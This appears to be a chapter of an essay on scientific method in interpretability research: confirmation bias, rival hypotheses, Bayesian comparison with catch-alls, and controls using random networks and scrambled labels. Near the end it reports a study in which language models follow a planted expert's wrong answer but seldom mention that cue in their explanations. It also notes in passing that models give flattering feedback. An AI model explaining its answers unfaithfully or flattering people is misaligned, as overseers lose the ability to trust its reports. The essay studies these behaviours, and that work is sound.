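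If the researcher notices that the neuron also fires on "during the summer" and "three weeks later", she can change her explanation to "dates and related expressions". This may be an honest improvement, but "related" has no clear limit, so she can count almost any further surprise as a success. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations. Another explanation was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It can be counted as right whether or not the neuron fires on a question mark, because the first half includes question marks and the second half excludes them.

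Huang and colleagues tested such explanations by treating each one as a set of words and phrases. They excluded sentences where it was unclear whether a phrase belonged to the set. A researcher can likewise decide whether "three weeks later" counts as a date before she checks whether it makes the neuron fire.

An explanation can also contain parts that no experiment has tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares two ways of checking written explanations of activations. A researcher can change the activation and see whether the model responds as the explanation predicts, or she can measure how well a second network rebuilds the original activation from the explanation. A good reconstruction shows that the text picks out the right activation, but not that every claim in the text about the activation's role is true.

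The researcher's choice of categories can mislead her too. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview with The Inside View. Another team had trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and wanted to know whether it kept track of the board. Simple probes couldn't read from its activations whether each piece was black or white, though more complex ones could. Nanda found that simple probes could read whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This distinction was more useful to the model because it had to predict moves for both sides. The team was right that the model tracked the board, but had labeled the pieces by color, as a person watching the game would.

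### Deciding when to stop

Nanda describes three ways he does research. In the first, he works out what should be true if his hypothesis is right and will "just repeatedly try to confirm it". When this goes well, he starts to worry about "wishful thinking" and moves to the second, which he calls red-teaming, where he designs experiments to break the hypothesis. In the third, he explores a confusing system without a definite hypothesis, and he credits this with most of his biggest insights.

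Nanda's confirming mode isn't a mistake, since any of those predictions could fail. But the switch to red-teaming depends on the researcher becoming uneasy at the right moment, and someone more confident, or with a deadline, might publish instead. Nanda also recommends starting with several hypotheses, perhaps ideally two, and expecting both to be wrong. Because this is one researcher's account of his own habits, we can't infer from it how often others make the switch.

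Stopping at the first success also makes a worthless explanation more likely to pass. Suppose that such an explanation has a 10% chance of passing any one version of a test by luck. After a failure the researcher tries another layer, then another corpus, then another threshold for what counts as firing, and stops when something works. If the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of the first five succeeds is

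1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Versions that share a network and some of the data aren't fully independent, so the real figure would usually be lower, though still above 10%. The researcher may have a good reason for every change, such as too few dates in the first corpus, but she would not have looked for it if the first test had succeeded.

### Writing up

If the final paper presents only the successful version, readers cannot tell that there were four others. Van der Ben and colleagues propose that papers reporting explanation scores state, at minimum, the corpus, how the researchers selected examples, how many times they repeated the selection, which model wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. Repeating the selection would show whether the date neuron's score is unstable, but not whether it is consistently too high because the researchers always select top activations.

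Lin and Liu examine a different omission in their audit, that of identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, a researcher who swaps an activation and sees the answer change may conclude that the information normally flows through that component. She is assuming that the swap didn't activate some other pathway that is usually dormant, which she can't verify from the size of the change.

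None of the ten papers in the audit had a section stating the assumptions behind causal claims. Five treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim without discussing those assumptions, and three partly did so. The two papers that distinguished measures of success from evidence for causal claims were both critiques of existing methods.

The audit's standard is strict. Lin and Liu found not even a partial test of an assumption in seven papers, including Huang and colleagues'. Elsewhere they write that this paper rests on an unstated assumption that single neurons are the right units to study. But Huang and colleagues also intervened on large groups of neurons and discussed at some length whether single neurons are the right units.

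Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and neither found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. The coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract seldom reveals which sections a paper contains, which weakens the result. Their agreement was also modest, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.26 and 0.56 across the four questions (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 papers used a measure of success in place of an assumption. Lin and Liu say that their hand-picked sample of ten cannot show how common the problem is.

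They propose a disclosure rule with five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or name a result that would count against it.
5. Discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the main assumptions were false.

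The fourth requirement does the most to counter confirmation bias, because the researcher has to think about how she could be wrong. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the section with boilerplate. Authors could also avoid the rule by describing their results without causal language, which would at least make their claims more modest.

### Bias and motive

None of these studies directly measured confirmation bias in interpretability researchers. An experimenter could do so by giving many researchers the same network and telling a random half that a neuron probably represents dates and the other half that it probably represents places. She could then compare which texts each group read, when they stopped and what they concluded. Bolukbasi and colleagues' blind annotation comes closest, but it measured how readily people see patterns, and the annotators had no favoured hypothesis.

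The overturned claims can't fill this gap, because they don't show why researchers made their original choices. Radford and colleagues may have highlighted the sentiment neuron because it was appealing, useful, or the most surprising thing they found. The later ablation is compatible with all three reasons. Lin and Liu's audit records that tests were missing but doesn't explain why.

The GPT-4 explanations show that bias may not require a motive. GPT-4 wrote and scored hundreds of thousands of them, and probably no one at OpenAI hoped that a particular neuron would represent days of the week. Many explanations still looked much better than they were, because the scoring texts rarely included cases that would have contradicted them. A researcher who badly wants to find a date neuron will make the same mistake as one who reads the top 20 activations out of habit. Both could discover it by reading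 a random sample of the 1,000 texts that make the neuron fire.

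## Writing strong rival hypotheses

A researcher who reads a random sample of texts may discover that her explanation of a neuron is wrong. She needs other explanations to compare it with, either to find a better one or to learn whether her successful tests are evidence for the one she has. Scientists recommended comparing rival explanations long before neural networks existed.

### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses

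In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, a lecture that *Science* printed in 1890, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin described how scientists become attached to their own ideas. A scientist explains a new phenomenon too soon, though she holds the explanation tentatively at first. Then she applies it to similar cases, adopts it as a theory, and finally uses it to choose what to investigate. Chamberlin called a theory at this last stage a ruling theory, and compared the scientist's feelings for it to those of a parent for a child. Even if she thinks she has an open mind, she may be only "lovingly tentative". Without noticing, she selects and magnifies the facts that fit her theory and neglects the rest.

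Earlier reformers had told scientists to collect facts and stop theorizing, which Chamberlin thought would make research lifeless. Others recommended using a single working hypothesis to guide the search for facts, without trying to defend it. Chamberlin considered this an improvement, but warned that a working hypothesis easily turns into a ruling theory. He advised scientists to develop every reasonable explanation from the start. He argued that a scientist who is the parent of a family of hypotheses can't give all her affection to one of them.

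Chamberlin also thought the method would help when a phenomenon has several causes. Geologists of his day disagreed about whether blocked river valleys, glacial erosion or bending of the Earth's crust had formed the basins of the Great Lakes. He believed that all three had contributed, so the problem was to measure how much each had done. Researchers would repeat the geologists' mistake if they argued about whether layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents truth along Poulis and colleagues' general direction or along their reversing one, since each carries part of the difference between true and false statements.

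Chamberlin admitted that his method has drawbacks. Several lines of thought are harder to explain than one, students prefer a simple story, and someone who weighs every piece of evidence may never decide what to do.

Chamberlin offered no experiments to show that working with several hypotheses divides a scientist's attachment among them. According to *Philosophy of science*, a set of online reading notes, the psychologist Anthony Greenwald doubted in 2012 that anyone could care about a competitor's theory as they would about a beloved adopted child. The notes object that Chamberlin wanted scientists to invent the alternatives themselves. But Chamberlin's lecture also allowed for adopted hypotheses, so Greenwald's doubt applies to at least part of the method, and a researcher who invents several hypotheses may still favor the first.

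### Platt's strong inference

The biophysicist John Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, combined Chamberlin's idea with experiments designed to exclude hypotheses. He recommended four steps:

1. Write down several hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment in which each possible outcome would rule out at least one of them, as nearly as possible.
3. Run it carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Divide the surviving hypotheses into more specific ones and start again.

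Platt compared this to climbing a tree and choosing a branch at each fork. He described the blackboards at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner worked. The top line showed the newest result, with two or three possible explanations below it, followed by experiments that could rule some of them out. He believed this habit was the main reason molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other fields.

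Chamberlin worried about the scientist's private feelings, while Platt was also concerned with relations between colleagues. He argued that if every scientist works with several hypotheses, the conflict is only between ideas, and disproving a hypothesis no longer means defeating a person. He also proposed that scientists ask themselves what experiment could disprove a given explanation, and what hypothesis a given experiment could disprove. A researcher about to run her truth probe on another thousand plain affirmative sentences would have trouble naming a serious rival hypothesis that the experiment could exclude.

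Platt's history has not held up well. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that he never showed that successful sciences use the method more often than others. They also argue that scientists in some of his examples didn't use it, and that other important discoveries came from different methods. The Science 2.0 blog post *Strong inference and distinction between soft and hard science part ii* points out that his examples had very few possible answers. DNA had either two strands or three, and even then no single crucial experiment decided the matter. Watson and Crick relied on measurements from several sources, chiefly Rosalind Franklin's X-ray work. A direction in a language model could track any of thousands of properties, so excluding one still leaves many to test.

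O'Donohue and Buchanan add that no experiment is logically conclusive, because each one also depends on background assumptions. Their example is a stone dropped from a tower. It landed at the base, which seemed to prove that the Earth was standing still, until Galileo's account of motion changed what the result meant. Similarly, if ablating a component has no effect, the component may be unimportant, or later components may have compensated for its loss.

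*Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?* (McDonald, 1992) describes an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to discover or approximate the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. McDonald agrees that a test must be able to fail to support anything, but finds no logical basis for ranking one kind of falsifying test above another in general, because their success depends on how the truth is related to the explanations that come to mind most easily. Klayman and Ha reached a similar conclusion about positive and negative tests.

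Davis (2006), in *Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, argues that both critics and followers took Platt too seriously, and that his article was meant more to inspire than to set out a formal method. It seems fair to use it that way. Platt's emphasis on exclusion suits some problems better than others. The Great Lakes, for example, had more than one cause, so nobody could have explained them by eliminating all but one. But his advice to choose experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results doesn't depend on his historical claims, because it follows from the likelihood ratio.

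### What makes a rival strong

Suppose a researcher collects true sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and false sentences, most of which are like "The city of Paris is not in France". She finds a direction along which the false sentences have high activation, and proposes that it represents falsehood. One rival hypothesis is that the direction responds to negation words such as "not".

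This is a strong rival partly because it explains the results she already has. Most of her false sentences contain "not" and her true ones don't, so a direction that detected the word would separate them almost as well as one that detected falsehood.

A competent critic would also defend the rival hypothesis, because Poulis and colleagues showed that negation can reverse a truth probe. A researcher can check whether a rival is defensible by asking someone who knows the field to write it, or to improve her version until they would be willing to argue for it.

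The rival hypothesis also includes a mechanism. An early layer could detect "not", and later layers could copy that information to the end of the sentence, where she measures it. If the direction detects negation words, then "never" should also raise the activation, and so should "not" in a question, which is neither true nor false. She couldn't derive these predictions from "the direction is spurious" because it doesn't include a mechanism.

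Finally, the two explanations predict different results on a test she can easily run. "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false but contains no negation word. The activation should be high if the direction represents falsehood and low if it responds to "not".

A researcher who wants her explanation to win will be tempted to test it against a weaker rival, such as the hypothesis that the true and false sentences separated by chance. She should rule out chance, but nobody who doubted her explanation was relying on it, and ruling it out provides no evidence against the negation hypothesis.

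Critics can also accept rival hypotheses that are too weak. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina (2015) examines disputes over whether animals understand what others see or know, in which sceptics offer a different explanation for each positive result. She argues that finding another way to explain a result doesn't by itself undermine the evidence for the original hypothesis or provide good evidence for the alternative. A critic of the falsehood direction can always say that it tracks "something correlated with falsehood", but that fits almost any result and didn't make this one more probable than others. A rival should count against a claim to the extent that it was plausible beforehand and would have led us to expect the result.

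### From a vague claim to a testable one

It is hard to write a good rival to a claim that is too vague to be proved wrong. Leavitt and Morcos consider the shortage of specific, falsifiable hypotheses the main obstacle to reliable interpretability research. They argue that too few researchers say beforehand which outcomes would support or undermine their explanation. They also criticize researchers for relying on unverified methods, leaving results unquantified, and seldom checking whether explanations help the people they are meant for.

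Leavitt and Morcos's main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in an image without using the network. Since outlines also attract human attention, a map that highlighted a cat's ears could seem to show that the network recognised the cat by its ears, whether or not the map reflected anything about the network. Leavitt and Morcos cite one experiment in which saliency maps didn't help people predict a network's answers, and another in which they helped only slightly.

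To show how to write a better hypothesis, they revise a claim about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one property of the input than to others. They start with the hypothesis that such neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function, which they call very weak because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The only possible rival is that the neurons are not the foundation, and no experiment could decide between the two.

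In the weak version, if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This adds a prediction that could fail, but it doesn't specify how many such neurons to expect by chance, and a network might contain them without needing them.

The average version of the hypothesis is that if selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy. It replaces "important" with a causal claim and adds an experiment that could contradict that claim. It still lacks a rival hypothesis, and accuracy might fall only because damaging any part of a network does some harm.

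The strong version predicts where harm should appear and how large it should be. If single neurons matter, ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and ablating the most selective neurons should reduce it most. The strong version also includes the rival hypothesis that networks rely more on directions that combine many neurons. If so, removing activity along a curve direction should reduce accuracy more than ablating single neurons does.

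Even the strong version needs some work. Leavitt and Morcos write that it separates whether selectivity is necessary from whether it is sufficient, but elsewhere they acknowledge that ablating single neurons can't test sufficiency. The comparison may also be unfair. A direction that combines many neurons could carry more activity than any one of them, so removing it might do more harm just because the disturbance is larger. A researcher could check this by removing the same amount of activity along unrelated directions.

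The researcher with the falsehood direction can revise her claim in the same way. "The model understands falsehood" is very weak, "some direction separates true sentences from false ones" is weak, and "shifting activations along this direction changes the model's verdict" is about average. A strong version would be that activation is high on false sentences whether or not they contain "not". If the direction responds to negation words instead, activation is high on true sentences with "not" and low on false sentences without it.

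### A list of dull rivals

Nanda writes in his advice to new researchers that he often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that its authors didn't test. He guesses that insufficient scepticism makes at least half of papers basically useless. The boring explanations are similar enough from study to study that researchers can work from a list. The table applies six of them to the falsehood direction.

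| Dull rival | How it could produce the result | A test that could separate it from falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| A word or position cue | The direction responds to "not", or to a word in a certain place | Use false sentences without "not" and vary the word order |
| Text frequency | False sentences are rarer in ordinary text, and the direction responds to rare wording | Compare common misconceptions with obscure truths |
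| Model confidence | The model is less sure about the false sentences, and the direction tracks its doubt | Compare true and false sentences on which the model is equally confident |
| A dataset artefact | Australia appears mostly in the false sentences | Use each city and country equally often in both groups |
| A generic effect of any perturbation | Any shift of that size changes the model's answer | Shift the activations equally far in unrelated directions |
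| A probe that learned the task itself | The activations identify the city and country, and the probe learned from its labels which pairs are true | Try the probe on cities and countries that it never saw in training |

Several of these rivals have already caused trouble in real studies. Chen's rule for passing fuzzing tests without reading the explanation used a position cue. Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction raised a rival close to the text-frequency one. The edge detector is another example, because it would have produced much the same picture whatever the network had learned.

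The perturbation rival applies only if the researcher intervened on the network, and the last one only if she trained a probe. She can often test several rivals at once. For example, she can test both the word cue and the dataset artefact by writing true and false sentences, some of each with "not" and some without, and using every city and country equally often in all four groups. She can also discover that the direction responds partly to falsehood and partly to negation, which she would miss if she assumed that only one explanation was correct.

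### A worked example

Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that her direction mainly represents falsehood, a 30% chance that it mainly represents negation words, and a 10% chance that it represents "something else". After a test, she updates these probabilities by multiplying each one by the likelihood of the result under that hypothesis, then dividing each product by their sum so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

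She first tries more sentences of the kind she started with, this time about rivers, and the false ones again have high activation. She had expected this with probability 0.9 if the direction represents falsehood, 0.8 if it responds to negation words, and 0.5 if it does something else. The new probability of falsehood is

(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.54 ÷ 0.83 = 0.65

The experiment succeeded, but her confidence has barely changed. The table compares the experiment with a test on false sentences that contain no negation word, such as "The city of Paris is in Australia". Both tests start from the original probabilities.

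| | Falsehood | Negation words | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **More of the same sentences** | | | |
| Chance of high activation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability after high activation | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| **False sentences without negation** | | | |
| Chance of high activation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after high activation | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
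| Probability after low activation | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.13 |

The second test is better because it could provide strong evidence against her hypothesis as well as support it. Before running it, she should assign a 38% probability to low activation, which would make negation words the leading explanation. The first test could also have produced evidence against her hypothesis, but she should have assigned that outcome a probability of only 17%.

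A weak rival can make the repeat experiment look as good as the discriminating test. Suppose she had never thought of negation words and had given the 30% to the idea that the direction responds to the first letter of the city's name. Under that rival, the probability of high activation on the false sentences would be about 0.1. Her repeat experiment would then have raised the probability of the falsehood hypothesis to 0.87, the same figure the discriminating test produced in the table. She would have been wrong to give that rival 30%, because a direction that tracked first letters would not have explained her earlier results either.

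These numbers are invented, and a real researcher would have to guess at hers. She would also have to treat each test as one result, because a hundred sentences written from the same template share the same flaws, so she can't multiply by the likelihood ratio a hundred times. Nanda thinks explicit numbers are usually overkill, but he recommends asking whether an observation was more likely under one hypothesis than the other, not only whether the favourite predicted it.

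### Explanations nobody has thought of

Nanda warns that the usual way of comparing hypotheses can mislead researchers who are still exploring, because it suggests that they can list all the possibilities. He writes that at that stage, most of the probability should normally go to an explanation they haven't thought of yet. The researcher with the falsehood direction gave that possibility only 10%.

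To find more alternatives, he suggests looking for anomalies that the current explanation leaves out, and asking other researchers, especially a mentor. He also recommends setting a timer for five minutes and listing ways the hypothesis could be false, or writing the best possible case for it and looking for weak points. Language models are an easy source of ideas but tend to give flattering feedback, so he suggests telling the model that a friend wrote the argument and wants harsh criticism, though he isn't confident that this works. He cautions against too much scepticism, since a researcher who refuses to explore an unproven idea may never learn enough to design a good test of it.

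The philosopher Kyle Stanford applies a similar worry to science as a whole. Evidence can fail to decide between known explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a correlation between violent video games and playground aggression, which bullying or neglect at home might also explain. Stanford is more concerned with serious explanations that fit the evidence equally well but that no scientist has yet conceived. He argues that scientists have repeatedly been in this position and probably still are, so they should withhold belief even from their best-supported theories about things they can't observe.

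*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes eliminative inference as ruling out the available theories until one remains, then concluding that it is true. That conclusion isn't justified if there are plausible theories nobody has considered. Stanford accepts that elimination usually works in everyday life, where people can think of all the relevant possibilities. Some narrow questions about networks are like this, such as whether activation rises when a sentence contains "not", but the question of what a direction represents is much more open. Researchers who studied the network that learned modular addition might have listed several ways to carry digits and eliminated all but one, without considering the Fourier method the network used.

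One proposed remedy is the catch-all hypothesis, which states that all the available theories are false. "Something else" is the catch-all in the worked example. In a discussion published in 1962, statisticians argued about whether a catch-all helps. Parts of the discussion appear in *G.A. Barnard* (2015) and *G.A. Barnard* (2017). One speaker said that adding "something else" to the list is quite workable, provided you honestly think it rather improbable. George Barnard objected that once the alternatives are unspecified, the probability of one hypothesis after an experiment can no longer be compared with that of another hypothesis after a different experiment.

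The worked example shows why Barnard was worried. The researcher assumed that "something else" had a 0.5 chance of producing high activation on the false sentences without negation, but she had no basis for this number because she didn't know what the something else was. The guess matters little here because she gave "something else" a probability of only 10%. Any chance from 0.1 to 0.9 would have put the probability of falsehood after high activation between 0.82 and 0.93.

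Now suppose she follows Nanda and gives the catch-all 70%, leaving 20% for falsehood and 10% for negation words. After the same result, the probability of falsehood could be anything from 0.22 to 0.69, depending on the number she made up, but the odds of falsehood against negation words are 18 to 1 in every case. She can therefore write that falsehood explains the result much better than negation words do, but she has learned too little about whether either hypothesis is right to write that the direction probably represents falsehood.

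The catch-all also has to change whenever someone proposes a new hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. Doctors who had considered "some unknown disease" must now list the new one separately and restrict the catch-all to diseases that are still unknown. The researcher would have to do the same if a colleague suggested that her direction responds to unlikely wording, since "The city of Paris is in Australia" is an unlikely sentence as well as a false one. Suppose she had thought of this at the start and given 40% to falsehood, 20% to negation words, 30% to unlikely wording and 10% to something else. If unlikely wording also had a 0.9 chance of producing high activation, the probability of falsehood after her successful test would have been 0.51 instead of 0.87.

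A catch-all is still useful for warning the researcher that both named hypotheses may be wrong. Suppose the direction has high activation on every sentence about Australia, true or false, and low activation on all the others. If this result had a 0.05 chance under each of the two named hypotheses and a 0.5 chance under "something else", the probability of the catch-all would rise from 10% to 53%. The researcher should then stop comparing the falsehood and negation-word hypotheses and go back to exploring, perhaps starting by checking how often Australia appears in her false sentences.

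## Controls with random networks and scrambled labels

One rival hypothesis to almost any interpretability claim is that the method would have produced the same result whatever the network had learned. In a well-known 2009 demonstration of this problem in neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found areas of the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs.

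A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If 10,000 volumes do not respond to the photographs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test anyway, about ten will pass. The salmon appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

The salmon was a null control, in which a researcher runs the same analysis on something that lacks the claimed structure. This lets her estimate, rather than guess, the probability of her result if her explanation is wrong, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

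*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) repeated the demonstration on a version of BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for patterns in the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations, but it wouldn't rule out a result that is far better than chance but no better than a random network would give.

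### Saliency maps and control tasks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of trained image classifiers and found that some saliency maps still looked plausible. These maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

Probes need a different control, because a probe is itself trained and may learn the task without much help from the network. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always be in category 3 and "run" in category 7. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang then compared the two accuracies:

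selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a researcher trains a simple probe and a more complex one to identify parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| Complex | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

The complex probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. The probe can memorise arbitrary labels almost perfectly, so it could have memorised the parts of speech too.

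Testing a probe on very different data can also rule out memorisation. For example, Marks and Tegmark's probes were trained on numbers, so they could not have classified Spanish vocabulary by memorising their training labels. But neither check shows that the network learned the property in training.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder isn't trained to find a particular property, so a control task doesn't fit it well. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the finished models and on several versions that had learned little or nothing. One version had the weights from before training. In another, they replaced every weight with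 random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers a model first uses to represent each token.

A language model then wrote explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder, and a fuzzing test scored the explanations. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

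Heap and colleagues also checked that the test could produce a low score. They ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance. The random networks had scored well because they still gave each token its own fixed list of numbers. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature in a random network that activates only on "Wednesday", and "the word Wednesday" is a good explanation of that feature.

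The trained models' features did differ from those of the random models, but the difference did not show up in the usual scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models mostly activated on one or a few tokens at every depth.

Trained and random networks don't always match. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that a similar kind of score distinguished trained single-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

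In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in activation space. The team froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a softer version, they let the decoder directions move only slightly. They tested these autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, open models from Google and Meta.

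| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well individual features pick out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely changing features edits the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They reached a similar conclusion with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

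Their partly random autoencoders could still learn a good deal. The softer version kept each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space rarely have a similarity above 0.1, so 0.6 is a large move towards a real feature. A good score for the softer version is therefore weaker evidence against autoencoders than the same score would be with fully random directions.

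### A test against many random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. She then randomises the network many times, repeats the whole analysis on each random version and calculates

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + random networks tested)

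A small p means random networks seldom match the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of the 20 matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

They applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 100 random networks for each. Probes for sentiment in BERT did much better than chance at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks at any layer. A random network can represent words such as "awful" and "wonderful" differently, which may be most of what the probe needs. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, but a test on 1,000 sentences may have been too small to confirm it.

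Probes for parts of speech did better, but only those on the middle layers beat the random networks. Their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always guesses the most common part of speech. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers. Probing studies should report how much the trained network adds.

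The third test used a list of places from a 2023 paper by Gurnee and Tegmark, which claimed that language models learn maps of the world. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They measured success with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Adding random layers on top of the trained embeddings reduced this to about 0.38 by the final layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly. The final trained layers clearly did better than the random ones, so the model had learned more about geography than its embeddings contained. But much of the information in the later layers was already in the embeddings, and a comparison with guessing alone would not have shown this.

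Méloux and colleagues call a comparison with random networks "a low bar". Passing it is evidence that training made a difference, but several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well, which is known as a problem of identifiability. They also suggest narrower controls, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained network, because each tests something different.

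### Maps and yield curves from simple models

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) had already raised a more general objection in response to the same 2023 paper. In *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, they argue that meaningful patterns in a model's activations should not be surprising, because any model that compresses data well will preserve some of the data's structure. They looked for such patterns in models that nobody would call intelligent.

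Altmeyer and colleagues' first example was a small untrained network. They gave it data about places in ten countries, including noisy versions of the coordinates and many irrelevant random numbers. A probe on its activations then placed the locations roughly where they belong on a world map. But they had put the coordinates into the input, whereas a language model receives only names. The example shows that a random network can pass information along, but it leaves open how much geography a model can get from names. The test on Pythia comes closer to answering that question.

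They also applied principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with a few numbers, to interest rates on US government bonds. The method has no understanding of economics, yet its first two components closely followed the average rate and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, which economists use to judge the state of the economy.

Their last example was a language model that other researchers had trained to classify US central bank statements by whether they favoured high interest rates. Probes on its activations could predict inflation, though not reliably better or worse than a simple forecast from past values. Altmeyer and colleagues then wrote sentences about birds, including one about keeping the number of doves on target to avoid "dovelation". Compared with random noise, the probe predicted higher inflation from sentences about growing bird populations and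 lower inflation from sentences about shrinking ones, though the effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

The probe had apparently learned to respond to language about things rising and falling, which is a good rival to the claim that the model understands inflation. But the result with birds doesn't establish what the model itself represents. The probe had learned only from statements by central bankers, so it might not detect a difference between prices and birds that the model represents.

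### Scrambling the labels

A random network is a poor control for an intervention, because it has no sensible answers to change. To test whether an intervention works because of what a direction represents, a researcher needs a second intervention on the same trained network that lacks only the property in question. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, calls the difference between the two specificity:

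specificity = effect of the tested intervention − effect of the matched null

Eftekharizadeh studied whether a language model, when explaining its answer, uses the information that caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this sentence, the three main models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Their explanations seldom mentioned the expert (in under 2% of cases for two models and 6.4% for the third). An explanation might still use the expert's opinion without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for signs of it in the activations.

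One method, activation patching, copied activations from the moment of answering into the moment of explaining. This moved the model's next-word predictions by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's opinion itself. Activations from a version in which the expert recommended a different option moved the predictions by 0.189. Almost none of the effect therefore depended on what the expert had said, so the first result was weaker evidence than it had seemed that information about the expert had carried over. The effect came mostly from copying activations into positions where they didn't belong.

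Eftekharizadeh's main method was to estimate how activations change when the expert's recommendation changes from one option to another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the resulting directions predicted these changes in new questions with an R² of 0.95. Eftekharizadeh then erased the relevant direction and measured the effect on the start of the explanation, using two controls. The first was a random direction drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The second was a direction fitted in the same way as the original, but after scrambling the labels for which options the expert had recommended.

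Erasing the real direction had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion. This was clearly larger than the effect of erasing the random direction in all three repetitions. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, with edits of about the same size. The remaining excess was small, though statistically distinguishable from zero in two of the three repetitions. The result still failed Eftekharizadeh's criterion, which requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the null's share of the effect to be below 50%.

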